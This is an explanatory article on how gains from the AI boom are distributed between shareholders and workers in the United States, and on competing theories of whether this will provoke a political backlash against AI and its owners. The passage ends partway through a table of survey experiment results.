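# Unequal gains from AI and the risk of a political backlash

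## Who has gained from the AI boom so far

The AI boom is the surge of spending on artificial intelligence, and on shares of companies that build or supply it, that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It has raised share prices, and a minority of households own most shares. Many other people have gained little from this, and some face higher electricity bills, slower pay growth or a threat to their jobs. Economists, political scientists and investors disagree about how this gap will affect politics. Some expect strict regulation, a turn to populist parties or even a danger to democratic government, while others expect a weak reaction or one aimed at some other target. The outcome depends partly on how large the gap is and who is on each side of it. The figures here come mostly from the United States, where official statistics cover both wealth and income in detail.

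### The terms

A capital holder is a person or household that draws substantial income or wealth from owning shares, businesses, property or other assets. The term covers a retired manager who lives on dividends, but not a nurse with $20,000 in a retirement account. Most capital holders also work, and many workers own a few shares, so the difference is one of degree. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the rest.

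Exposure measures how much imports, robots or AI could affect a job, a place or a person. High exposure can mean a loss or a gain. A lawyer, for example, may lose work to AI or use it to get more work done. Exposure scores are also rough. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey in which researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked nearly 14,000 workers what they used AI for. A standard score predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but under 17% did, because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes made them cautious.

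Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those who hold power, or run a project, have the right to do so. People may grant it because the results are good for them, which is output legitimacy, or because they had a say in the decision, which is input legitimacy. A railway that nobody voted for can earn output legitimacy by charging low fares and running on time. The legitimacy gap is the difference between what people think they should get from a project, whether results or a say in decisions, and what they think they do get. Because both are beliefs, a gap could open even while everyone's income was rising, and share prices could double without opening one.

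Backlash means organised political opposition strong enough to slow, restrict, tax or reverse a change already under way, for example by passing a law that halts construction. Complaints in opinion polls are not enough. Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and it can be left-wing or right-wing. Either can occur without the other. A town council that rejects a data centre (a warehouse of computers that runs AI and other services) after a routine planning hearing has joined a backlash without being populist, and a populist can win office on immigration and leave the AI companies alone.

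### Who owns the shares

Share ownership in the United States is widespread but very uneven. A Gallup poll in April 2026 found that 58% of adults owned some stock, directly or through a fund or retirement account, according to The Motley Fool. Far fewer people own individual shares. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) cites the latest US Federal Reserve survey, which found that 19.0% of families did in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000.

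By value, the poorer half of households held only 1.1% of all shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series. Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* that the richest tenth own 88% of the stock that households hold outside retirement accounts. The value of shares held by the richest 0.1% of households rose from $11.3 trillion in early 2025 to $13.3 trillion a year later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. With about 135 million households in the country, that is a gain of roughly $15 million per household in this group.

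The households between the middle and the top tenth may matter more for politics because there are so many of them. They held only 17% of publicly traded stock by value in 2025, according to a November 2026 speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Housing was a common asset for this group, and its value grew more slowly than the value of businesses. Such a household may be comfortable and own a home that has risen in value, while still falling further behind the people above it. In 2025, the median household had $215,000 in wealth, while entry to the top 1% took $16.3 million.

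It is harder to determine how much of the rise in share prices comes from AI. *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites another report's estimate that AI companies accounted for over 80% of US stock market gains in 2025. Lichtenberg reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley projects AI-related stocks will account for nearly 40% of the growth in large companies' earnings in 2026 and 2027. These estimates can both be right, because share prices, unlike earnings, move on hopes about distant profits, and because both figures depend heavily on which companies count as AI companies. Even the lower figure makes AI a leading source of new share wealth.

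That wealth has shifted the overall distribution of wealth. Morgan Stanley's economists found that American households became about $21 trillion richer between early 2024 and early 2026, and that half of the increase came from directly held shares, which made up only about 30% of total wealth. By late 2026 the richest 1% held 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since records began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3%, according to Beren (2026) in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that "early gains are flowing to the owners of models, data, and infrastructure" (quoted by Gardels in *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*).

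### Profits, pay and jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Barr noted that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic and dropped especially steeply over the past year.

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives a lower figure still, with pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. This figure is different because it covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms, government and non-profit bodies and adds an estimate for the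 self-employed. Because self-employed income mixes wages with profit, the Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees. Any labour share therefore involves some guesswork, and Barr acknowledged that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the decline, but a downward trend remains after adjustment.

Two decades of decline came before the AI boom, so AI can at most have accelerated something that had other causes. The rise in profits is also hard to attribute to AI alone, because it extends well beyond technology companies. The economist Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that after-tax corporate profits reached 12.2% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics,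 590% in fossil fuels and 292% in chemicals (largely drugs), while the whole economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley found that the profit margin of non-financial companies reached 15.2% of gross value added (the value of what they produce, less what they buy in from other firms) in the second quarter of 2026, close to the highest since the Second World War. Companies had raised their prices while their costs per unit barely moved. Lichtenberg concludes that firms used AI as cover for raising prices, but this goes further than the evidence he gives, because Gapen's figures establish that prices rose but don't show why. In the following quarter, output per hour in these companies was 5.0% higher than a year before and profit per unit was up 18.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so by then higher productivity was contributing to profits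 alongside higher prices.

Pay has barely changed after inflation. Real hourly pay and benefits in non-farm businesses rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.4%. In the year to the second quarter, real hourly pay fell 0.1%, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Jobs have not disappeared on any large scale. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000. But low unemployment is less reassuring than usual. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, whose note Lichtenberg cites, attributes it largely to people leaving the labour force, including older workers whose gains on shares let them retire. Slow hiring makes it hard for the remaining workers to move to better-paid jobs, and wage growth was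 at its weakest since May 2021 when Kelly wrote.

The investment firm Apollo tried to isolate AI's role in this. Its economists Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok matched records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with official wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared pay growth before and after 2023. In occupations with high exposure to AI, real wage growth slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to those with low exposure, and employment did not change significantly. The slowdown was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and undetectable for the best-paid quarter. Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers are losing about $28 billion a year in pay growth, or around $4,800 each.

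Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, and anything else that held back pay in those jobs after 2023 would look like an effect of AI. The estimate is therefore only suggestive, though Apollo itself calls the total conservative. But $28 billion a year is small compared with the trillions that shareholders have gained. So far the gap has widened mainly because owners have grown richer, and only slightly because AI has held down workers' pay. This matters politically because people may well react differently to losing something than to watching others gain.

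### A smaller share of a larger total

Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it. AI then raises output to 150 while the labour share falls to 45%. Workers' income rises by an eighth, from 60 to 67.5, while owners' income more than doubles, from 40 to 82.5. Owners receive 42.5 of the extra 50.

The workers can buy more than before, but they have fallen far behind the owners. With output at 150, their share would have to drop below 40% before they were worse off than at the start. They gained only because output grew enough to outweigh their smaller share. If AI had raised output only to 120, the same 45% share would have left them with 54, less than the 60 they started with.

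Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the happier case is the likelier one. Their starting point is an identity. The average wage *w* equals the labour share *λ* times output per worker:

*w* = *λ* × (*Y* / *L*)

where *Y* is total output and *L* the amount of labour. If output stayed fixed, a higher labour share would always mean a higher wage. But output does not stay fixed, because the labour share reflects how much of the work people do and how much machines do. A method of production that leaves nearly everything to people gives them nearly all the income, and there may be little income to give. Somewhere there is a labour share at which the wage is as high as it can be. Autor and Kausik prove that this best share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual labour share is above it, further automation lowers the share and raises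 the wage.

They then estimate that the labour share is above its wage-maximising level in all twelve of the industrialised countries they examine. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) is associated with a rise of about 2.4% in the average wage. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

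The proof assumes a competitive economy and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the labour and capital doubles the output. Autor and Kausik state that the result also requires the labour share to be falling because of innovation or the accumulation of capital. They would expect a falling labour share to lower wages directly if companies were instead using market power to keep more of their revenue. Even if the average wage rises, wages in some sectors may fall. The paper's American data stop in 2019, before the present generation of AI.

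It is unclear which case fits 2026. Barr listed technology, industries dominated by fewer companies and weaker bargaining power as researchers' explanations for the fall in labour's share. Only technology fits easily within Autor and Kausik's theorem. Gapen's quarter of price-driven profits looks more like the case they exclude. Real pay has risen by only 0.7% in a year, which is compatible with a mixture of the two. Autor and Kausik's paper gives good reason not to infer lower wages from a lower labour share, but it is a weak basis for predicting that wages will rise.

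Averages also hide differences among workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. As AI becomes more productive, the pay of the engineers and researchers who build it grows faster than GDP, because the rest of the economy has to compete with the AI sector for them. Teachers, doctors and others whom AI helps without replacing see their pay grow in line with GDP. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators or customer service staff, have to compete with it on price. As AI gets cheaper, their pay falls even as the economy grows. This is all theory, including the clean division of workers into types, but it implies that AI will affect workers differently and that some of the biggest winners may be salaried employees.

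### How far a portfolio protects a household

Well-paid professionals hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, but they also own most of the shares. A Morgan Stanley team led by Heather Berger found that median pay was $97,000 in high-exposure occupations and $46,000 in low-exposure ones, and concluded that the affluent may be safer than they seem. In the bank's model, a top-earning household whose pay falls by 1% needs its portfolio to rise by just 4% to offset the loss.

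The 4% figure is probably so high because households spend only a little of each extra dollar of wealth on paper, so it takes many dollars of share gains to replace the spending that one dollar of pay supports. The top fifth of earners hold $49.8 trillion in shares and earn $8.3 trillion a year from work, so a 1% pay cut costs them $83 billion. A rise of less than 0.2% in their shares would match that loss dollar for dollar. A 4% rise is worth about $2 trillion, and $83 billion is about 4.2% of that, which implies that households spend roughly 4 cents a year for each dollar of added wealth.

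The same rule can be applied to the bottom 40% of earners, who hold $1.7 trillion in shares and earn $1.8 trillion. We calculated this from Morgan Stanley's totals; the bank did not publish it.

| | Top 20% of earners | Bottom 40% of earners |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | $49.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Yearly income from work | $8.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Cost of a 1% pay cut | $83 billion | $18 billion |
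| Share gain needed, at about 4 cents per dollar | $2 trillion | $430 billion |
| The same gain as a rise in the portfolio | 4% | about 25% |

So the poorer group needs a rise about six times as large. The exact figure is uncertain because poorer households probably spend more of any windfall. If they spend 10 cents per dollar, the required rise drops to about 11%. But these are group totals, and a household with no shares gets no protection from any rise.

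The affluent still have reason to care how AI affects their pay, because their shares protect them well only against small cuts. By the 4% rule, a lawyer who lost half her pay would need her shares to triple to make up the loss. She could sell some instead, since the top fifth hold on average six years' pay in shares, but if she were selling her savings to cover the mortgage, she would be unlikely to feel that she had gained from AI.

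### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Gains on paper can also be lost. Share prices were close to their peak in late October 2026, when *American Households Own More of the Stock Market* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that household share ownership was at its highest since the dot-com era. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Shares in chip makers lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), also reported a worry that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, so some of the fall reflected fear of a political backlash.

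The wider market fell less. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell about 9%, from 7,744 on 28 October to about 7,059 in the prices published with Liverance's article of 22 November. If the portfolios in the table fell by the same percentage, the top fifth would have lost about $4.4 trillion, more than half of its annual pay, and the bottom 40% about $150 billion. By the 4-cent rule, these losses would reduce spending as much as a pay cut of about 2% for the top fifth and well under half a percent for the bottom 40%.

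A slump of this kind narrows the wealth gap without raising anyone's pay. It could also hurt people who never gained from the rise, if companies respond by cutting jobs or wealthy customers stop spending.

### Gains and losses outside the figures

These statistics leave out what people gain from using AI. Someone who uses a free chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, or to understand a medical result a week before the appointment, gains something that appears in neither wages nor wealth. Such benefits may reach people who own no shares. The national accounts don't show how large these benefits are, and costs that people notice every week draw attention away from them. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2025, 58% of adults said that changes in prices had made their finances worse.

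Pensions spread stock ownership more widely than the figures on directly held shares suggest. The richest 1% own more stock than the bottom 90% combined, according to The Motley Fool, but they hold under 12% of the savings in defined contribution pensions, whose value depends on investments. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* percentiles puts that group's share at 10.6%, and its *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* adds another 1.2%. Around 61% of adults have some kind of retirement account. Many of them have therefore gained from AI shares, perhaps without knowing it, though a 35-year-old worker cannot easily spend the gain for decades.

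Comparing share gains with wages also mixes time periods, because a share price includes profits that investors expect years from now, while a wage pays for work already done. If AI later brings cheaper medicines or shorter working weeks, people without shares will gain in ways that today's figures don't include. If the expected profits never arrive, owners will lose wealth that the statistics already count as theirs. And if the profits arrive because AI can do most of the work people are now paid for, the small wage losses that Apollo measured will have captured only an early and small part of the effect on workers.

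## The view that unshared gains will bring a backlash

The losses economists have measured so far are small, but many people expect a backlash anyway. They think anger will come from the contrast between a few people's new wealth and everyone else's bills, so it could arrive well before AI takes many jobs. In *The Revolt Against the Billionaires* (Shah, 2026), the writer Sonia Shah argues that cheaper food and rent would not be enough to end the unrest of autumn 2026. She thinks people are enraged because they cannot afford groceries while billionaires put up mansions and "giant data centers no one wants". Adrian Wooldridge, a columnist in Newsday, expects resentment of AI to change world politics more than any other force, including the arrival of refugees in rich countries.

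### The argument step by step

1. The gains from AI go to a small group, and everyone can see it.
2. Many other people lose something because of AI, or expect to.
3. They see this division as a choice that an elite made and could have made differently.
4. A politician names that elite as the culprit and offers a remedy.
5. Enough voters agree that governments tax, restrict or stop the industry.

A stock market listing makes it easier to see who has gained from rising share prices, and by how much. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. By the close, its founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held shares worth $433 billion, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). Steven Rattner, a former adviser to President Obama, posted a chart comparing this with the $432 billion net worth of the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families. That is roughly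 $82 million per person against $9,600 per family. The comparison is a poor guide to living standards, because net worth subtracts debts, so a family with a decent income and large student loans can count as having nothing. Even so, the post drew more than a million views, and within two weeks a progressive think tank had printed the figure in the newsletter *Warren Buffett was a "less bad" billionaire* (Collins, 2026), with a picture of protesters carrying "Stop Tech Oligarchs" signs.

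The second step requires only that people expect to lose. In the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*, Tej Parikh writes that more than 70% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast. He expects the economic pain to be "more frontloaded and visceral" than the gains, because companies need time to learn how to create anything new with the technology.

Much depends on the third step, because a worker who blames bad luck has nobody to vote against. Wooldridge thinks the heads of AI companies have made themselves targets by warning of AI's dire consequences while they keep building it. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has speculated that some categories of job could be "totally, totally gone". An executive who predicts mass job losses while raising the money to build the software can't blame outside competition the way a manufacturer who closed a plant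 in 2003 could blame Chinese prices.

Politicians are already offering the fourth step. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, gave the keynote speeches at a Washington conference held to demand a stop to AI. Both attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind it, as Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, recounts in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026).

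### How long people will wait their turn

Americans have long lived with large fortunes, so anyone predicting a backlash has to explain why people would tolerate a gap for years and then stop. The economist Albert Hirschman offered an explanation in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973). He imagined a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right-hand lane starts to move, the drivers on the left cheer up, though they are still stuck, because they think their turn is coming. If only the right-hand lane keeps moving, they suspect cheating, and eventually some of them illegally cross the double line between the lanes.

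Hirschman called the early good mood the tunnel effect. People take others' success as a sign that they may soon do well too, and for a while this hope outweighs envy. He wrote that such tolerance is "like a credit that falls due at a certain date". He cited a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas in which nearly half the residents said their own situation had got worse over five years. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like them, and pointed to the jobs that friends and other Brazilians had found.

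Michael Rothschild turned the idea into a small model in the paper's appendix. One group's income grows at a steady rate *g* while the other group's stays flat. For someone in the second group, the change in contentment since the start is, in simplified notation,

Δ*W* = *g* × *t* × (*H*e^(−*ht*) − *E*)

where *t* is the time that has passed, *H* is the strength of hope at the start, *h* is the rate at which hope fades, and *E* is the strength of envy. Suppose hope starts out four times as strong as envy and halves every five years. Contentment then rises for about four years, starts to fall, and is back where it began after ten. The growth rate *g* affects neither date. Faster growth at the top only makes people more hopeful at first and angrier later. Rothschild mentioned other versions, in which hope depends on the size of the gap, and in those a faster boom could bring the turn forward.

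If AI follows this pattern, the timing of a backlash depends mainly on when people stop expecting a share of the gains. It could come without a crash or a wave of layoffs. Hirschman stressed that the mood can turn just because time passes, and that rulers may get no warning, so a few calm years after the release of ChatGPT would be poor evidence that people accept the gap. Matt Gertken, a strategist whom Parikh quotes, says a sudden event could also trigger a backlash, such as a cyber attack that has the same effect on AI as the Three Mile Island accident had on nuclear power.

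Americans may have been waiting to share in the gains from technology since long before ChatGPT. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, judging by the past 20 years of technology. If he is right, they had already lost much of their patience before the AI boom started.

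Some people may never have hoped to share in the gains. Hirschman described another reaction, in which people take someone else's advance as a sign that they will soon be worse off themselves. He had in mind peasant societies where people believe the amount of wealth is fixed, but AI gives the fear a firmer basis. If investors bid up a company because its software can do accountants' work, an accountant who reads about the share price learns that she may soon be worse off, so she has no reason to be patient.

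People's tolerance of unequal gains also depends on how they explain others' success. Hirschman thought they would accept gains that came from luck, because they might be lucky next, but not gains that came from favouritism. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) used his image of cars stuck in a tunnel to explain the Occupy Wall Street protests, adding police who let a few selected cars out by a special path. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours luck as the explanation, telling an interviewer that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading the AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Even people who believe him may not be reassured, since hardly anyone expects to lead the next AI company.

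### Rodrik's four channels

Hirschman's theory covers when people lose patience, but not whom they vote for afterwards. The economist Dani Rodrik addresses that question in *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik, 2020). He traces four channels from an economic shock to success for populists, two through what voters want and two through what politicians offer. He developed this framework for trade, immigration and finance. His column on AI, *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (Rodrik, 2026), treats the loss of human thinking as a greater concern than the loss of jobs, so applying the four channels to AI goes beyond what he argues there.

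Losses can change votes directly. A voter whose region loses jobs to imports may back a candidate who promises protection, and a translator who loses work to AI may back one who promises to tax AI companies. The direct effect should be weaker for AI, at least for now, because measured losses are small and because imports hit whole towns at once, whereas most of the translator's neighbours do other work.

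Economic losses can also feed a backlash through identity. Insecure people draw a sharper line between "us" and outsiders, and long for an older order. Rodrik suspects that this channel is stronger than the direct one, because globalisation gives people foreigners to blame. An experiment he ran with Rafael Di Tella suggests that the parallel with AI is weakest here. They showed people a made-up news story about a factory that might close with the loss of 900 jobs, and varied the reason. When the reason was automation, support for import protection rose by about five percentage points. It rose more than twice as much when the company was moving the work to France, and four times as much when it was moving the work to Cambodia.

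The experiment probably understates anger at technology, because people could choose only between import protection and payments to the unemployed, not a tax or ban on the machines. But Rodrik also notes that global banks largely escaped after the 2008 financial crisis, while Chinese exports and immigrants became targets. This suggests that voters may blame others even when there are rich culprits.

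An older case gives the backlash view more support. The American populists of the 1890s attacked bankers in their own country and opposed tariffs, which they thought enriched the same elite. They lost at the time, but the progressive income tax they wanted became permanent after a constitutional amendment in 1913. So a backlash can target a domestic elite, though policy may take decades to change.

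Politicians can change their party platforms in response to a shock even if voters' preferences stay the same. Examples are easy to find in the politics of AI. Parikh lists Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres and a warning from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that his party would pay a "political cost" for taking money from pro-AI groups. In Rodrik's account of trade, the dislocation comes first, but these politicians have acted before most of the expected losses from AI, so they may be responding to polls or to fear.

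In the last channel, a party that represents the rich draws voters' attention away from economics. As inequality grows, the typical voter's economic interests move further from those of the rich, so such a party gains more by campaigning on race, religion or immigration. If a party close to AI's owners did this, the result could be populism without a backlash against AI. Rodrik found almost no systematic research on this channel, even for trade.

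### Who expects a backlash, and what they stand to gain

Amodei gave the best-known version of the warning in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the inequality he foresees justifies higher taxes on moral grounds. He also makes a practical argument to billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". He compares present fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was worth about 2% of US GDP. Elon Musk's had already passed that share, and Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He thinks a backlash is already under way but "unfocused", with much of it aimed at things he does not regard as real problems, such as data centres' water use.

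His argument assumes that voters will keep the power to impose a tax, which he doubts elsewhere in the same essay. It also assumes that the voters' version would be the bad one, which makes it also an argument for letting the rich help write the law. However, he accepts that the tax could fall on AI companies in particular, including his own, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Unlike a tax, though, a pledge lets the donors choose which causes to fund.

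In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* presents it as a warning of the same danger that Amodei described, but the words Axios quotes are about "power and wealth becoming more concentrated" and do not mention revolt. In the passages that Gardels reproduces in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI writes that it will have failed if AI ends up "controlled by, and benefiting only a few". It also cites the New Deal as proof that democracies can adapt to upheaval. OpenAI therefore supports the first two steps of the backlash argument but is fairly hopeful about what follows.

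Critics have concentrated on OpenAI's motives. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* points out that the company, valued at $852 billion, has an "existential financial interest" in the spread of AI, though it finds the redistributive ideas solid. Salvaggio (2026) calls the document a "policymercial" and notes that OpenAI was under pressure from an upcoming share listing. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* that others dismissed the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) objects that such schemes entangle business with government. These criticisms give more reason to distrust the remedies than the forecast, although a company that tells the public its product will upend society is also telling investors how powerful the product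 is.

Politicians can also benefit from predicting a backlash. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said of the popular anger that "the pitchforks [are] here", though he opposed a proposed tax on his state's billionaires. Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine, opened his campaign by saying that "the enemy is the oligarchy". A candidate who predicts a revolt and offers to lead it gains if people believe him, much as an executive gains by appearing to have foreseen it. Because of these interests, the fact that so many people on opposite sides expect a backlash is weaker evidence than it looks.

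Some scholars would welcome a backlash. The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, expects existing inequality to make AI's harms worse unless AI provokes "a much-needed pushback". Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, sees a danger to democracy, because people are more likely to take part in it when they believe they are getting a fair share.

### What should happen if the view is right

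On this view, hostility to AI should depend on what people expect for themselves. Among people with similar jobs and incomes, those who expect to gain should be the least hostile, and hostility should grow as that expectation fades, even in a year with few layoffs. Giving people an early, visible share of the gains should therefore delay a backlash, though it would help much less if people mainly object to having no say. Welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populists. *What is Work For?* (2026) treats this as a puzzle, and it is a difficulty for the backlash view. A defender could answer that benefits paid after people lose their jobs don't give them hope of moving up.

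If this view is right, people will also direct their anger at the owners of AI, and this will lead to taxes on the owners' wealth. A sceptic would expect people to blame immigrants instead, or the anger to go no further than local disputes over data centres. The anger will also grow as the fortunes grow, if the view is right, whereas anyone who thinks AI will strip ordinary people of their bargaining power would expect their resistance to have less effect over time.

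In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election, although it was "a total nonfactor" in 2024 and was not on Gallup's list of voters' main concerns when he wrote.

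## The view that the reaction will be weak or aimed at other targets

By 2016 machines had been replacing American factory workers for decades. When a national election survey that year asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology (Wu 2021, *Misattributed blame?*). Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the problem, and her campaign website mentioned it six times. Trade and immigration got far more attention.

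Some researchers expect AI to follow the same pattern. They accept that it may cost many people money but doubt that those people will turn against the technology or its owners.

### Why people may spare the technology

Most people cannot tell whether AI will help or hurt them, so they don't know whether restrictions on AI would protect them or hold them back. Textile workers competing with cheap imports, by contrast, are sure that the imports hurt them and that restrictions would protect them.

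Most people also think the losses will fall on someone else. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Wu cites a 2016 American survey in which two-thirds expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. People who think this way may tell pollsters they favour regulation, but they have little reason to campaign for it.

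Uncertainty doesn't always calm people, though. A cautious person may oppose a gamble even when the odds favour her, and the backlash view assumes only that people expect a loss. So the argument from uncertainty depends on people staying optimistic about their own prospects, and one wave of layoffs in their line of work could end that optimism.

People also like what technology does for them. In a 2011 survey that Wu cites, only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing. Few would give up cash machines to save bank tellers' jobs. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people in Spain saw new workplace technology as positive on average and that few wanted to slow it down. Lower prices may win support too, since *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein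 and colleagues) found that people cared at least as much about prices as about jobs.

Using AI seems to have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), people who received help from generative AI came to see more benefits in it and became less keen to limit it. They also moved to the left and wanted more generous social policy. Those views would suit a politics of sharing AI's gains better than one of stopping AI.

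Many of the professionals most exposed to AI also own shares, which gives them some reason to stay calm about small pay cuts.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines do

People who do get angry may blame something other than AI. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, like Rodrik, think it matters that voters can blame foreigners when jobs move abroad, whereas no obvious group of outsiders gains from automation (*Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*). Wu adds that politicians find foreigners easier to campaign against. A wall or a tariff is a simple remedy, but it is hard to persuade voters that higher productivity is bad for them.

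Wu tested this idea with the 2016 election survey. She matched about 2,650 people's job descriptions to estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation, then compared their political views. Workers at higher risk of automation were more hostile to immigration and trade agreements. After she allowed for party, education, nationalism and attitudes to other ethnic groups, the odds of a more restrictive answer were higher for a worker at maximum risk than for one at no risk, by a factor of about 1.6 on immigration and 1.4 on trade. The pattern also held among people whose work could not move abroad, so competition from foreign workers is unlikely to explain it.

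The study shows a correlation, and people in easily automated jobs may differ from other workers in ways that Wu could not measure. Her later experiment, reported in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023), is better evidence of cause. Reminders that technology displaces workers made Republicans more likely to want limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to restrict the technology.

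In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told people about the threat of automation to see whether learning that machines were the bigger danger to jobs would make them less hostile to trade and immigration. Their views did not change, and neither did their support for retraining programmes. Zhang told Axios, in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and that they might instead feel threatened by outsiders.

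Wu and Zhang agree that machines attract little anger, but their explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If Wu is right that people redirect their economic fear, job losses from AI would strengthen populists who campaign against immigrants. Those losses might do little for such politicians if hostility to immigrants has largely separate causes, as Zhang suggests.

### Three speeches and a petition

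Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on how political talk about AI affects people, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024 to find out why parties had said so little about AI when voters seemed worried about it.

Concern about AI was common. In the control group, which read no speech, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. But people knew little about AI. Only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots work from three options, even with a small payment for a right answer.

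Everyone outside the control group read one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

- The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work. The speaker would promote AI and not let "misplaced fears" stop it.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". The speaker would protect workers.
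- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, gave both sets of arguments and promised to promote AI while protecting workers.

The researchers then asked people whether politicians should intervene, and why. They also offered three real Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, and people could say they would sign one or none. The table gives each speech's effect, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

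| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

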